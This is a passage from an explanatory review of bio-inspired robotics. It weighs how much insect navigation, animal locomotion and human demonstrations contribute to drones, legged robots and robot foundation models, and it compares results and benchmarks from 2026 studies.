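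Copying more of the insect's brain made the results worse. The supplement compares Bee-Nav's smaller network with Antcar's mushroom-body model, which learns only whether home is to the left or right. In a simulated open scene with simple shapes, the mushroom-body model reached home by a meandering route. In a simulated forest it often got stuck, even after Ou and colleagues increased its Kenyon cells from 5,000 to 50,000. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, versions of the model scored 47 and 52 per cent, compared with 80 and 96 per cent for the two Bee-Nav networks.

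This comparison does not show that a real mushroom body navigates poorly, because the model leaves out feedback connections and several places where synapses can change. A referee asked whether the model did worse because of its learning rule or because it could output only "left" or "right". The team replied that a version with more directions might do better, but did not build one.

Another referee wrote that, from a practical point of view, the biological inspiration was "largely irrelevant", except as a pointer to useful properties such as needing little computation. The remark came in a passage about how far small robots still are from widespread use, and the team's reply began, "We agree with the reviewers' analysis here." The team then defended the method by describing drones that monitor crops in greenhouses, which need to be cheap and light enough not to hurt anyone, and neither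 of these advantages depends on bees.

Yet the same referee later said that the paper's greatest strength was that it had turned a strategy observed in nature into a working system. The two comments are compatible, since a greenhouse owner has no reason to care where the idea came from. It is less clear whether engineers needed insects to think of the strategy. Sailors have long used path integration, which they call dead reckoning, and steered by landmarks near the coast. Insects showed that a very small brain can navigate this way over kilometres, and their learning flights suggested how a robot could teach itself the landmarks.

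One referee also called the algorithm "not strikingly original", because the team had already published it in simulation, and considered the real flights the main advance. The other was still dissatisfied with the explanation of where the method would work, and expected it to suit only a small fraction of possible environments. The team answered that a network's errors during training would show that a place was unsuitable before the drone flew off, and added successful tests in five more simulated settings. They also noted that insects have similar trouble. Bumblebees in greenhouses take much longer to find their box when it stands at the end of one of many identical rows, so growers put a conspicuous object beside it.

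### Learning from the robots about insects

Ou and colleagues also looked for signs that bees learn the way their drone does. Path integration drifts during the learning flight, which makes the training targets slightly wrong, so the team's analysis predicts that homing by sight will follow a winding path. In radar recordings of 36 honeybee flights, the bees did fly straighter far from the hive than near it, and faster, averaging 5.8 metres a second compared with 4.0. But a bee might slow down and wander near its hive for many reasons. After the referees questioned how much this showed, the team moved the analysis out of the main paper and called it preliminary.

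Misiek and colleagues used a robot to test a specific theory about ants. An ant's first learning walks are short and full of turns on the spot, called pirouettes, and later ones are longer and straighter. The theory is that this change comes from a mismatch between two estimates of the direction of the nest, one from path integration and one from remembered views:

mismatch = (angle between the two estimates) / 180°

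Their 15-kilogram robot heads outwards when its two estimates of the nest's direction differ by less than 25 degrees. Otherwise it circles the nest. As the mismatch adds up, the robot stops every so often to turn a full circle and take about five pictures, and eventually it goes home. A network modelled on the mushroom body, with one output for each of eight directions, learns from the pictures and the nest direction that path integration provides for each one.

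The team started from scratch six times and recorded 44 walks on a lawn at the University of Sussex. The average greatest distance from the nest rose from 4.2 metres on the first walk to 15.2 metres on the fifth and later walks, while pirouettes fell from 6.7 to 2.8 a minute. Memory of the views also improved. In separate tests, the researchers put the robot down 12 metres from the nest and let it search by sight alone. The centre of its search was on average 13.9 metres from the nest in the first test and 1.8 metres in the fifth and later tests.

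The robot's walks were bound to grow longer once its two estimates agreed, because its program contained that rule. The experiment tested whether the estimates would agree despite slipping wheels, moving clouds and an uneven lawn. They agreed well enough, with the average mismatch falling from 86.5 to 35.7 degrees. This result makes the theory more plausible but does not show that ants use the same rule.

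The rule could also help engineers, because the Bee-Nav drone makes learning flights only when people tell it to. In an earlier simulation by the Sussex group, a changed scene made the two estimates diverge again and set off new learning, as happens in experienced ants. Ou and colleagues suggest giving their drone a similar ability, so that it would make another learning flight if someone removed an important landmark. The Sussex robot's results also show that a network based on the mushroom body can guide a machine outdoors, though less precisely than Bee-Nav.

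Designers could also borrow the insect brain's division of labour. In *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, Staples (2026) built a controller with separate parts for heading, memory and choosing between actions such as approaching and avoiding. The heading part starts out as a ring, like the central complex, and the memory activates only a few of its cells at a time, like the mushroom body. In a flat simulated world, the controller had to reach food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. After six training runs, its average score was −2,799, compared with −3,778 for an undivided network of similar size with a memory and −4,728 for one without a memory.

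The advantage over the network with memory is only about twice its standard error, so it could partly be luck. Even the best controller's score implies that it spent many steps within the predator's reach. Staples also did not test a divided controller without the insect-like features, so any benefit might come from dividing up the work rather than from those features.

### What a bee can still do

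Bee-Nav brings a drone to within half a metre of its base but does not handle the hardest part of getting home, which is recognising the base and landing precisely on it. In the experiments, the researchers ended each flight once the drone was close enough. The Sussex robot also stopped short, returning to within 2.1 metres of the nest on average. After each walk, someone had to put it back in the right place and reset its path integration, whereas ants reset their own after entering the nest.

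An insect that misses its nest begins a systematic search, but the drone does not. Ou and colleagues propose adding such a search, along with a compass and an uncertainty signal from the drone's network. They also acknowledge that the drone has learned only one place. If it stored several places as vectors from home, it could subtract one vector from another to find a shortcut between two places. The team has not built this, and it would be harder to do with neurons alone.

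Bees can fly to places they have never visited. A returning forager performs a dance that signals the direction and distance of food to other bees. In one experiment that Ou and colleagues cite, bees recruited by the dance set out for a feeding site 2.3 kilometres from their hive and most often began searching about 200 metres from the site.

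## Walking and running machines

Of the two robots that learned their own way home, one flew and the other rolled on wheels, so neither had to walk. A legged machine can fall at every step. Engineers have tried to make legs work either by copying the circuits or rules that animals use, or by training a controller with reinforcement learning in a simulation and then moving it to the robot. Four-legged robots have set several of their recent records with trained controllers, which require surprisingly little knowledge of nervous systems to build.

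### Copying the animal's rhythm

The spinal cord of a vertebrate contains central pattern generators, circuits that make their own rhythm, which is why a cat can still step on a treadmill after surgeons have cut its spinal cord off from its brain. Engineers usually replace the neurons with oscillators, one for each leg or joint. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the points that two legs have reached in their stepping cycles, written as angles:

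dθ₁/dt = ω + k × sin(θ₂ − θ₁ − φ)

dθ₂/dt = ω + k × sin(θ₁ − θ₂ + φ)

Here ω sets the pace, k is the strength of the link between the legs, and φ is the lead that the second leg should have over the first. Subtracting one equation from the other shows how the actual lead, δ = θ₂ − θ₁, changes:

dδ/dt = −2k × sin(δ − φ)

If the second leg gets too far ahead, δ shrinks, and if it falls behind, δ grows, so the legs settle at the intended difference. With k at 2 per second, a small error after a stumble shrinks by about 63 per cent every quarter of a second. A φ of half a cycle makes two legs alternate, and a φ of zero makes them hop together. With four legs, the same kind of link produces the familiar gaits. The table shows each leg's position as a fraction of a full cycle.

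| Gait | Left front | Right front | Left hind | Right hind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trot | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pace | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bound | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best-known robot of this kind is the salamander that Auke Ijspeert and his colleagues in Lausanne described in 2007. Biologists had found that weak stimulation of one region of a salamander's brainstem makes it walk, and stronger stimulation makes it swim. Ijspeert's team proposed that the oscillators for the legs run more slowly than those for the trunk and stop when the brainstem's signal gets too strong. When the team turned up a single signal in the robot, the robot stepped faster, then folded back its legs and swam with waves running down its body. This showed that the proposed arrangement could produce the switch from walking to swimming, though a real salamander might do it differently.

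Walknet, which Holk Cruse and his colleagues in Bielefeld developed from experiments on stick insects, gives each leg its own small controller instead of using a central clock. The controller switches between pushing backwards and swinging forwards according to the leg's position. A few rules connect neighbouring legs. For example, while one leg is in the air, the leg in front of it is held back from lifting. Different gaits then appear at different speeds, although nobody programmed them. This is mostly strategy-level knowledge, since the rules came from observing how legs move rather than from tracing neurons.

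A rhythm alone does not keep a body upright. The fly's leg circuits produced a rhythm in simulation, but the fly still tipped over. An engineer who uses oscillators must also decide how the robot should respond to a slope, a push or a missing foothold, and writing all those responses by hand is slow.

### Training in simulation

With reinforcement learning, the engineer writes down what counts as success and leaves the movements to the training. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) used a very simple reward for Minitaur, a small four-legged robot:

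reward = distance gained − 0.008 × energy used

The reward formula contains nothing about animals or gaits. If distance is in metres and energy in joules, it subtracts 8 millimetres of progress for each joule of work by the motors, so a gait that uses 50 watts more is worthwhile only if it is at least 0.4 metres per second faster. A trial ended after 1,000 steps, or as soon as the body tilted by more than about 29 degrees, so the controller collected no more reward after a fall.

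The result depends on how heavily training penalises energy use. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, in simulations of another robot, a fairly high penalty cut power use by more than 30 per cent but made the robot follow the commanded speed less accurately. Training failed when the penalty was higher still.

Engineers randomise the simulated physics to keep the controller from relying on the simulation's errors. Between trials, the training program varies the ground's friction, the body's mass, and the motors' strength and response delay. A controller that works across the whole range has a good chance of working on the real robot, whose values should fall within that range. If the range is too wide, the controller may become overcautious.

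Engineers transfer the trained network by copying it onto the robot's computer, but the transfer often fails because of the motors. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) measured a delay of 76 milliseconds between command and movement in the Mini Pupper 2, a $300 robot. At two strides a second, each leg would be about 15 per cent of a stride late. A controller trained with instant motors would keep correcting errors that had already changed, so the simulation has to include the delay. This is dynamical knowledge about a motor rather than an animal, and engineers can measure it directly. The worm modellers could not do this with synapses.

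The two approaches can also be combined. *Gait in Eight* (2025) trained a 12-kilogram robot to walk by practising on its own legs, without a simulation. In one version the network set the target angle of each joint directly, and in the other it controlled the joints through a central pattern generator, a biological idea that the engineer can try alongside other options.

### Speed, distance and energy

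At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a two-legged robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) reports that it also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds. Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026) gives the previous year's winning time for the 400 metres as 88 seconds. In April 2026, a robot from the phone maker Honor had beaten the human half-marathon record while navigating by itself. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) gives the times.

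Four-legged robots are further behind the animals they resemble. China Daily's *Chinese-made robotic dog rivals human sprinters* (2025) reports that the 38-kilogram Black Panther reached 10.3 metres a second on a treadmill. A greyhound weighs less and runs much faster.

| Test | Robot | Person or animal |
|---|---|---|
| Two legs, 100 m | Tiangong Ultra, 8.64 s | Usain Bolt, 9.58 s |
| Two legs, 400 m | Tiangong Ultra, 38.15 s | Wayde van Niekerk, 43.03 s |
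| Two legs, half-marathon | Honor's robot, 50 min 26 s | Human record, 57 min 20 s |
| Four legs, top speed | Black Panther (38 kg), 10.3 m/s | Greyhound (about 30 kg), about 17 m/s; cheetah (about 50 kg), about 26 m/s |
| Four legs, energy per distance | RAIBO2 (about 45 kg), 0.25 | Typical mammal of 45 kg, about 0.4 |

People are slow runners for their weight, so the first three rows are easier for a machine to win than the fourth. An ostrich, which also runs on two legs, can reach about 19 metres a second, while Tiangong Ultra averaged 11.6.

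The last row compares the cost of transport:

cost of transport = energy used / (weight × distance)

RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from the Korean university KAIST, ran a full marathon in November 2024 in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on one battery charge. The team published the design in Nature in September 2026. *Korean quadruped robot's marathon triumph featured in Nature* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that the robot used about 1,280 watt-hours and could have continued to about 65 kilometres. It used less energy than estimated for a mammal of the same weight running at the same speed, based on a formula that Taylor, Heglund and Maloiy fitted in 1982 to measurements of many species. The comparison favours the robot somewhat, because it leaves out the energy lost in generating electricity and charging the battery, whereas the animal's figure includes everything its body burns. Even so, the robot's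 efficiency is a considerable achievement.

The animal would still go further, because fat holds so much energy. At the rate the mammal uses energy, one kilogram of body fat would last roughly 200 kilometres.

These robots also had help that animals do without. RAIBO2 carried a camera but no software to interpret the road, so a person steered it by remote control. In Krywko's *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*, Katie Byl, an engineer who was not involved, said it was "basically running blind". She added that humanoids racing in China had needed a crew to jog beside them and change their batteries several times. In its first record run in Beijing, Tiangong Ultra stood still for almost a second after the starting signal and ran into a padded wall at the end. In AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), the sports scientist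 Parunchaya Jamkrajang said that nobody had yet seen such a robot decide to slow down to avoid a collision.

The evidence on rough ground consists mostly of single feats. KAIST says that Hound, an earlier 45-kilogram robot, has climbed slopes of 22 degrees and stepped over obstacles 35 centimetres high. It also ran 100 metres in 19.87 seconds with a single controller trained entirely by reinforcement learning. Zhejiang University's White Rhino broke Hound's official record for four-legged robots in 2025 with a time of 16.33 seconds. The university says it can also run steadily on loose sand and carry 100 kilograms. None of these results show how often the robots fall on unfamiliar ground, which matters most for animal-like competence.

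### Are the parts to blame?

In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) asked why animals still outperformed robots in range, agility, and robustness (the ability to keep performing when the body or the ground changes). They divided runners into five subsystems and compared the biological and engineered versions of each.

| Subsystem | Engineering's advantage | Biology's advantage |
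|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram | Fat stores about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as batteries |
| Frame | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff for its weight as bone, and about ten times as strong | More varied internal structure, which can stop cracks |
| Actuators | Electric motors can deliver at least ten times the power of muscle per kilogram | Muscle gives 2 to 5 times the torque per kilogram of a motor without gears |
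| Sensors | Strain gauges detect far smaller changes | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors |
| Control | Signals travel at least 1,000 times faster | Brains have far more neurons and synapses than brain-inspired chips |

Neither the animal parts nor the machine parts are better overall, so Burden and colleagues concluded that the parts explain only a little of the gap between animals and robots. The rest must come from integration, the way the parts work together. The researchers doubted that anyone could make a cyborg with the best parts of both run like an animal, even in a simulation with unbreakable limbs, ideal motors and perfect information about the body and the ground.

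"Why animals can outrun robots" gives four reasons why it is difficult to integrate a robot's parts. Engineers have no good measures of agility or robustness to aim for. Improving one part can make another perform worse, as when a bigger battery adds weight that the legs must carry. Parts connected by feedback can behave in ways that they don't on their own. There are also too many possible combinations of parts to try them all.

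The argument works by elimination, so it depends on an accurate comparison of parts. Burden (2024), in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, concedes that energy storage explains the difference in range when the runner cannot refuel, and that sensors spread throughout the body could be a real advantage. The cyborg is a thought experiment, and the group is guessing that it would fail. The number of neurons is harder to interpret. Burden points to a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures and can still fly and find a host. Running may therefore not need a large brain if the body is suited to it.

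The review claimed that animals were faster than robots at every size, but two years later a human-sized robot can outrun people on a flat track. The claim about integration has held up better, and RAIBO2 is good evidence for it. According to Krywko, the KAIST team found that about two-thirds of a walking robot's energy is lost as heat in the motors and their electronics, and the rest in gears, slipping feet and the jolt of each step. The team made the legs lighter and used the saved weight for a larger battery. They also chose motors that needed less current for the same torque, and rewarded the controller for putting the feet down softly and not slipping or overheating. These changes reinforced one another, but the motors and circuits were also better than before, so better parts still mattered.

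Tiangong Ultra improved in a similar way. Its developer told AsiaOne that it had a lighter torso, better motors, a wider range of movement and new control software, but did not mention any new finding about animals. Stopping, turning and coping with surprises remain the weak points, much as one would expect from the review.

### What the trained machines still take from animals

Biology's clearest contribution is the body plan. Engineers knew from animals, before they built anything, that four legs, each with a hip and a knee, or two legs under an upright trunk, would work. They do change the proportions, however. Popa reports that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres to make it a better sprinter.

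Engineers have also copied the elasticity of animal legs, whose tendons store energy as a leg lands and return some of it as the leg pushes off. *Learning-based Design and Control for Quadrupedal Robots with Parallel-Elastic Actuators* (2023) tested springs on ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by walking it round a running track until the battery was empty. The robot covered 2,640 metres without springs and 3,000 with them. After correcting for the state of the battery, the gain was about 11 per cent. Black Panther 2.0 also has spring-based joints, and the American Ceramic Society's *quadruped robot sprints 100 meters in 10 seconds* mentions running shoes modelled on a cheetah's feet. In each case the engineers needed to know what a tendon or a paw does, but very little about the nerves that control it.

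Recorded movement can also replace part of the reward. In 2020, Xue Bin Peng and his colleagues trained a robot to imitate recordings of a real dog, rewarding the controller for matching the dog's posture from moment to moment. The engineer needs neither a numerical description of a good trot nor a theory of how the dog produces one. A recording is less useful when the robot's body works differently from the body recorded. Bolt covered 100 metres in 41 steps, while Tiangong Ultra appeared to take more than 50 shorter, quicker steps in its first record run. The roboticist Park Suhan told AsiaOne that this gait seemed to reflect what the motors do best rather than an attempt to run like a person.

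### Fly wiring in other bodies

None of these machines uses an animal's wiring diagram. Two studies from 2026 tried to use the fruit fly's nervous system in robot control, but only in simulation.

In *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a network of 3,609 artificial neurons in a simulated Unitree G1, a two-legged robot. The neurons carry labels from MaleCNS, a map of a male fly's nervous system, and 135 are labeled as motor neurons. A trained output stage turns the activity of those 135 into targets for 15 joints in the legs and waist.

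The robot had to walk for 12 seconds on seven kinds of terrain, including slopes, stairs and rough ground, at three speeds and from three starting directions. It succeeded in 61 of the 63 runs. A reference controller succeeded in 62, but it also received 187 measurements of ground height. To succeed, the robot only had to stay up and move forwards far enough, and in one successful run it drifted more than three metres to the side.

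Guan and colleagues then erased the network's activity before every decision. The robot fell within 1.3 seconds in all 21 runs, although the intact network had succeeded in 19 of them. The controller therefore depends on activity carried over from one moment to the next. But the erasure also removed the neurons' influence on one another, so the test cannot separate the effect of memory from that of wiring. A branch of the controller meant for a depth camera contributed nothing.

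The study does not show that the fly's wiring helped. Guan and colleagues did not have the original biological connections or the network's training records, so it is unknown how much of a fly's wiring the network contains. They also did not compare it with a scrambled network given the same training, the control that made FlyGM's results informative. They cite much smaller controllers, including one that made a simulated two-legged robot walk with six oscillators, so there is no evidence that walking needs thousands of fly-like neurons.

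In *FlyCNS*, Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026) borrowed much less from biology. They treated the legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, as four modules that exchange messages with a central coordinator. Walknet divides control among the legs in a similar way but has no coordinator. They studied how well the robot could follow commands when the number of messages was limited.

Zhang and colleagues took one ratio from the fly's connectome and used reinforcement learning for everything else. They compared the variety of connections carrying signals from the legs towards the brain with that of connections running the other way, and found a ratio of about 55 to 45. During training, a small penalty encouraged the robot to divide its messages between the two directions in the same proportion.

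FlyCNS scored 0.882 out of 1 for following commands when its nominal budget was a quarter of the full traffic. The table shows results for randomly generated commands, averaged over three training runs.

| Controller | Score | Bits sent per step | Share of traffic going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages sent | 0.934 | 8,224 | 50% |
| FlyCNS | 0.882 | 1,823 | 44% |
| Fixed schedule | 0.547 | 2,090 | 50% |
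| Learned schedule without the fly's ratio | 0.436 | 2,091 | 50% |

FlyCNS clearly did best among the controllers with a limited budget, but the fly's ratio is unlikely to be the reason. The trained robot sent 44 per cent of its traffic upwards, not 55, which is further from the fly than the two controllers that were never given the ratio. The penalty was also tiny. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, a split of 44 to 56 adds only about 0.0003 to the quantity that training minimises. They did not run the simple test of training a version with the ratio reversed. Until someone does, the benefit could just as well come from another part of the training, such as the way the budget tightened in stages.

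## Hands: robots that learn to handle objects

Rewarding distance covered was enough to teach Minitaur to walk. It is much harder to write a reward for a neatly folded shirt, or to simulate how the shirt will crumple, so engineers teach robots to handle objects mainly from recordings of people doing it. That makes handling a good test of the view that data can replace biological knowledge. *Introducing Index*, from the California robot maker Figure, treats generalisation, the ability to cope with new places and objects, as a problem of data.

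### How a robot foundation model works

A robot foundation model is a large network trained on many tasks, and often on many kinds of robot. Engineers can use it as it is or train it further for one job. Most of these networks are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026.

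π0.7 has about five billion adjustable numbers. Four billion belong to a network that started out as Gemma 3, a Google model already trained to connect pictures with text, so the robot training did not have to begin with what a fridge looks like. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the motor commands, up to 50 a second. The model receives pictures from a camera at the front of the robot and one on each wrist, along with the positions of the joints.

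The basic method is imitation learning from teleoperation, in which people steer the robot's arms by remote control. Training adjusts the network to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

log p(a | o, c)

Here a is the next short sequence of commands in a recording, o is the camera and joint readings from just before it, and c is the instruction. The better the network predicts what the person did, the higher the score.

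A network that predicted a single average movement would fail whenever there are two good ones. Suppose some operators pinch the rim of a mug 4 centimetres to the left of its centre, and others 4 centimetres to the right. The average is the centre, where the gripper would close on air. The action expert avoids this with a technique called flow matching. During training, the program mixes each recorded movement with random noise, n:

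x = s × a + (1 − s) × n

The share of real movement, s, varies between 0 and 1. Given x and s, the network learns to predict a − n, the direction from the noise to the movement. To choose a movement, the robot's computer starts from pure noise and takes several small steps in the predicted direction. Depending on the noise, it ends up at the left grasp or the right one, and rarely in between.

Ai and colleagues also trained the model on videos of people, material from the web and the robots' own attempts, including failures. To keep it from learning bad habits, they labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. An operator can then ask for a fast, high-quality performance without mistakes. In one test, the team ranked its laundry recordings and trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent, and on all of them. Models trained with the labels kept improving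 as the team added worse recordings, while more data could make models trained without labels worse.

Reinforcement learning can further improve a trained model. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced a method that lets a model improve through its own practice, and used it to produce specialist models for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes. π0.7, a single network trained partly on recordings of these specialist models, matched their success rates and was faster at building boxes and folding the harder laundry.

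### Results from 2026

| Test | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 folds a T-shirt | Robot arms that had never been used for laundry | 80%, against 80.6% for expert operators |
| Helix 2.5 tidies a room, makes a bed or folds towels | 30 homes and objects new to the robot | 237 of 420 trials (56%) |
| Best of five methods on four tabletop tasks | University-style laboratory test, one arm | 118 of 160 trials (74%) |
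| Best model on the RoboDojo-Sim leaderboard | Simulation | 36% |
| Throwing objects into a target (PhyDEX) | Research benchmark | Under 3% for every model |

In the shirt test, Ai and colleagues used π0.7 to control a pair of long, heavy industrial arms. They had recorded laundry folding mostly on small, light arms, and never on the heavy pair. The model did about as well as ten human operators who had an average of 375 hours of teleoperation practice but were also folding a shirt with the heavy arms for the first time. It gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited these arms, although the operators had often tilted the gripper on the small ones. The operators were working through a robot, however, and would hardly ever fail to fold a shirt with their own hands.

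Across its tests, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on familiar tasks and 60 to 80 per cent of the time on unfamiliar ones. It is hard to say what counts as unfamiliar. Physical Intelligence's blog post *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that had to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given one general instruction, the robot made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and a second network trained on those spoken steps could later give the instructions instead. The team searched the training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some related material from a public data set. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they cannot be sure which skills are new, and argue that recombining old ones is what matters.

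Figure's test gives the clearest evidence that data from people helps. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that a model not first trained on Index, the company's collection of recorded human behaviour, succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), gives the number of trials and says that the evaluation was blind. To pass the tidying test, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys without a person having to step in for safety, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. The model trained on Index had the same design and the same training on the three chores, so the difference must come from Index. Both models had learned the chores in other places, so the test involved familiar jobs in new homes with new objects. Figure chose the homes and ran the test itself.

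The robots are slow. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), Helix 2.5 tidied a room in about a minute and a half in Figure's video but took more than five minutes to fold four towels. That is over 75 seconds per towel, while a person can fold one in about ten.

Researchers' tests tend to produce lower scores. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compared ways of training a model to predict how a scene will change, and ran 40 trials of each task on a real robot arm. The best method raised success from 61 to 83 per cent on two static tasks, such as putting a block under a box, and from 29 to 65 per cent on two dynamic tasks. On RoboDojo-Sim, a leaderboard for simulated tasks, a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI came first with 36 per cent, ahead of entries from Nvidia and OpenAI, according to 环球网's *Manifold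 AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a robot model that could control a humanoid's whole body, but Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, judged that its dexterity still lagged. In November, the company released a successor meant to improve dexterity, reliability and safety (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

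Some of these models already control robots in commercial use. One company packs orders with robots that run on an earlier Physical Intelligence model. It told Physical Intelligence that with each new version, the robots failed less often and packed more items per hour. The company still employs people who take over remotely when a robot gets stuck.

### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a longtime MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by training on films of people, however much investors spend. Films show where the hands go but leave out what they feel, which he considers essential.

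The human hand feels a great deal. Fortune (2025) cites Brooks's figure of 17,000 receptors for light touch. They are of four main kinds.

| Receptor | What it responds to | What it tells the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel | Steady pressure on a small spot | Edges and shape |
| Meissner | Slight movements of the skin | That an object is starting to slip |
| Pacinian | Fast vibration over a wide area | What the tip of a held tool is touching |
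| Ruffini | Stretching of the skin | The direction of a pull, and the position of the fingers |

Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, report how far the fingers have bent and how hard they are pulling.

Lifting a glass shows why this information matters. To hold it between finger and thumb without dropping it, each must press with at least

force = weight / (2 × friction)

A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the coefficient of friction between skin and dry glass is 0.6, two fingers gripping it from opposite sides must each press with about 2.5 newtons. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.3, that force must double. A camera may not show that the glass is wet, but people feel it begin to slip and tighten their grip within about a tenth of a second. A robot without touch can squeeze harder as a precaution, which works for a towel but can break an egg.

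Brooks describes an experiment from Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson's laboratory, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in about seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she needs about four times as long and fumbles repeatedly.

Brooks argues that nobody knows how to record touch and add it to the data robots learn from. He points out that learning from raw data succeeded first with speech, pictures and text, which engineers had spent decades learning to capture and store in forms that suit human ears, eyes and language. A microphone needs to measure only air pressure at one point, and anyone can play the recording back. Touch has no equivalent, because what a fingertip senses depends on how soft and damp the skin is and how the finger moves. A recording from one hand would therefore not fit another with different skin or sensors. Researchers also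 haven't agreed on what to measure.

### Can cameras or new sensors replace touch?

π0.7 has no touch sensors in its grippers, which have just two parallel fingers, yet it can peel vegetables and make espresso. Robots can partly make up for missing touch because their cameras can sit on the wrist, where people have no eyes. The joints also supply a crude sense of force. A robot's motors typically push harder the further a joint is from its commanded position. If a gripper that should have closed completely stops 6 centimetres short, something 6 centimetres wide is in the way, and the gripper is pressing on it.

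The numbed woman did eventually light her match, so Brooks's example shows that people handle small things much better with touch, but not that the task is impossible without it. Results since his essay suggest that he underestimated how much robots could do with vision. A humanoid can now make a bed in a stranger's home about half the time. Mistakes matter less with toys, towels and bedding, though, because they don't break when a robot squeezes too hard, and the robot can try again if it drops them.

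The throwing test favours Brooks's view. *PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on throwing objects with a robot arm, which requires some idea of each object's mass, balance and friction. Every model scored below 3 per cent. The models did much better when given the true values, at least for uniform objects and a single stationary target. People get this information by picking an object up and feeling its weight. The models may also have scored low simply because people who record demonstrations for robots seldom throw anything.

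Engineers have meanwhile started to add touch. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the predecessor of Helix 2.5 takes input from sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms and head. To learn how much the fingertip sensors contribute, someone would have to compare the same robot with and without them. Binghao Huang and his colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024. They covered a robot's grippers with a flexible sheet of pressure sensors, each about 3 square millimetres, and trained the robot from demonstrations. It did significantly better than a robot that used vision alone, especially at handling fragile objects and shifting objects within its grip.

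Recording equipment is also improving. *XRoboToolKit-T* (2026) presents a teleoperation system with touch sensing, so demonstrations include contact as well as movement. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) lists products including a haptic glove, which lets its wearer feel some of what a robot touches, and a robot with touch sensors. Some laboratories use a soft gel pad with a tiny camera behind it that films how the pad deforms. This turns touch into pictures, which neural networks already handle well.

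These sensors weaken Brooks's claim that nobody knows how to record touch, but engineers still have only a small amount of touch data. A gel pad and a pressure sheet produce different kinds of data, and neither matches what skin feels. Index is huge and grows quickly because people can contribute through a phone app, but a phone can't record what their fingers feel.

### What the builders took from biology

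Building these models took almost no biological knowledge. It did not require a map of the brain areas that control the hand, or the rules by which a child learns to grasp. Humanoids share the general shape of the human body, which makes it easier to transfer movements from people to robots. π0.7's two-fingered grippers resemble it even less. The models' artificial neural networks are based partly on early ideas about the brain, but so is nearly all modern AI.

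The recordings, however, come from people. Each one captures thousands of small decisions made by a human nervous system about where to grip and when to let go. Operators cannot explain these decisions, but training copies them without anyone having to state them as rules. The method therefore uses strategy-level knowledge that nobody has written down. Data has replaced the study of how people handle objects, but people who already have the skill are still needed to make the recordings.

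Learning from recordings also takes a great deal of data. Figure says that Index takes in about 35 minutes of recordings every second. That is about 50,000 hours a day, more than twice as long as a five-year-old has been awake. The child starts with an inherited body and brain, has a sense of touch, and can test what happens when it pushes something. Biologists might be able to tell engineers which of these advantages most reduces the need for data, but those building the largest models have gone ahead without knowing.

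### Tools without hands

A New Caledonian crow has only a beak and feet, but it can make a hooked tool from a twig and use it to pull insects out of holes. In 2018, Auguste von Bayern and her colleagues gave eight of these crows short sticks and a box with food too far inside for the sticks to reach. Four of the crows pushed two pieces together to make a stick that was long enough, without being taught how. One later made tools from three and four pieces.

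An octopus handles objects with even less of a skeleton. It has roughly 500 million neurons, about two-thirds of them in its arms, and its suckers can taste what they touch. It can search a crevice it can't see into and pull out a crab.

Both animals do things that the household tests leave out. The crow has to notice that its stick is too short, work out what would help, and judge through the tip of the tool whether it has reached the food. The octopus has to identify an object by feel while bending an arm that has no joints. Neither has watched a recording of the task, and nobody coaches them through the steps. Helix 2.5 can look for toys on an unfamiliar floor and try again after a failed grasp, but a person has already decided that the toys belong in the basket, whereas the crow works on the box because it wants the food.

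## Rats: learning from reward, and a simulated rat

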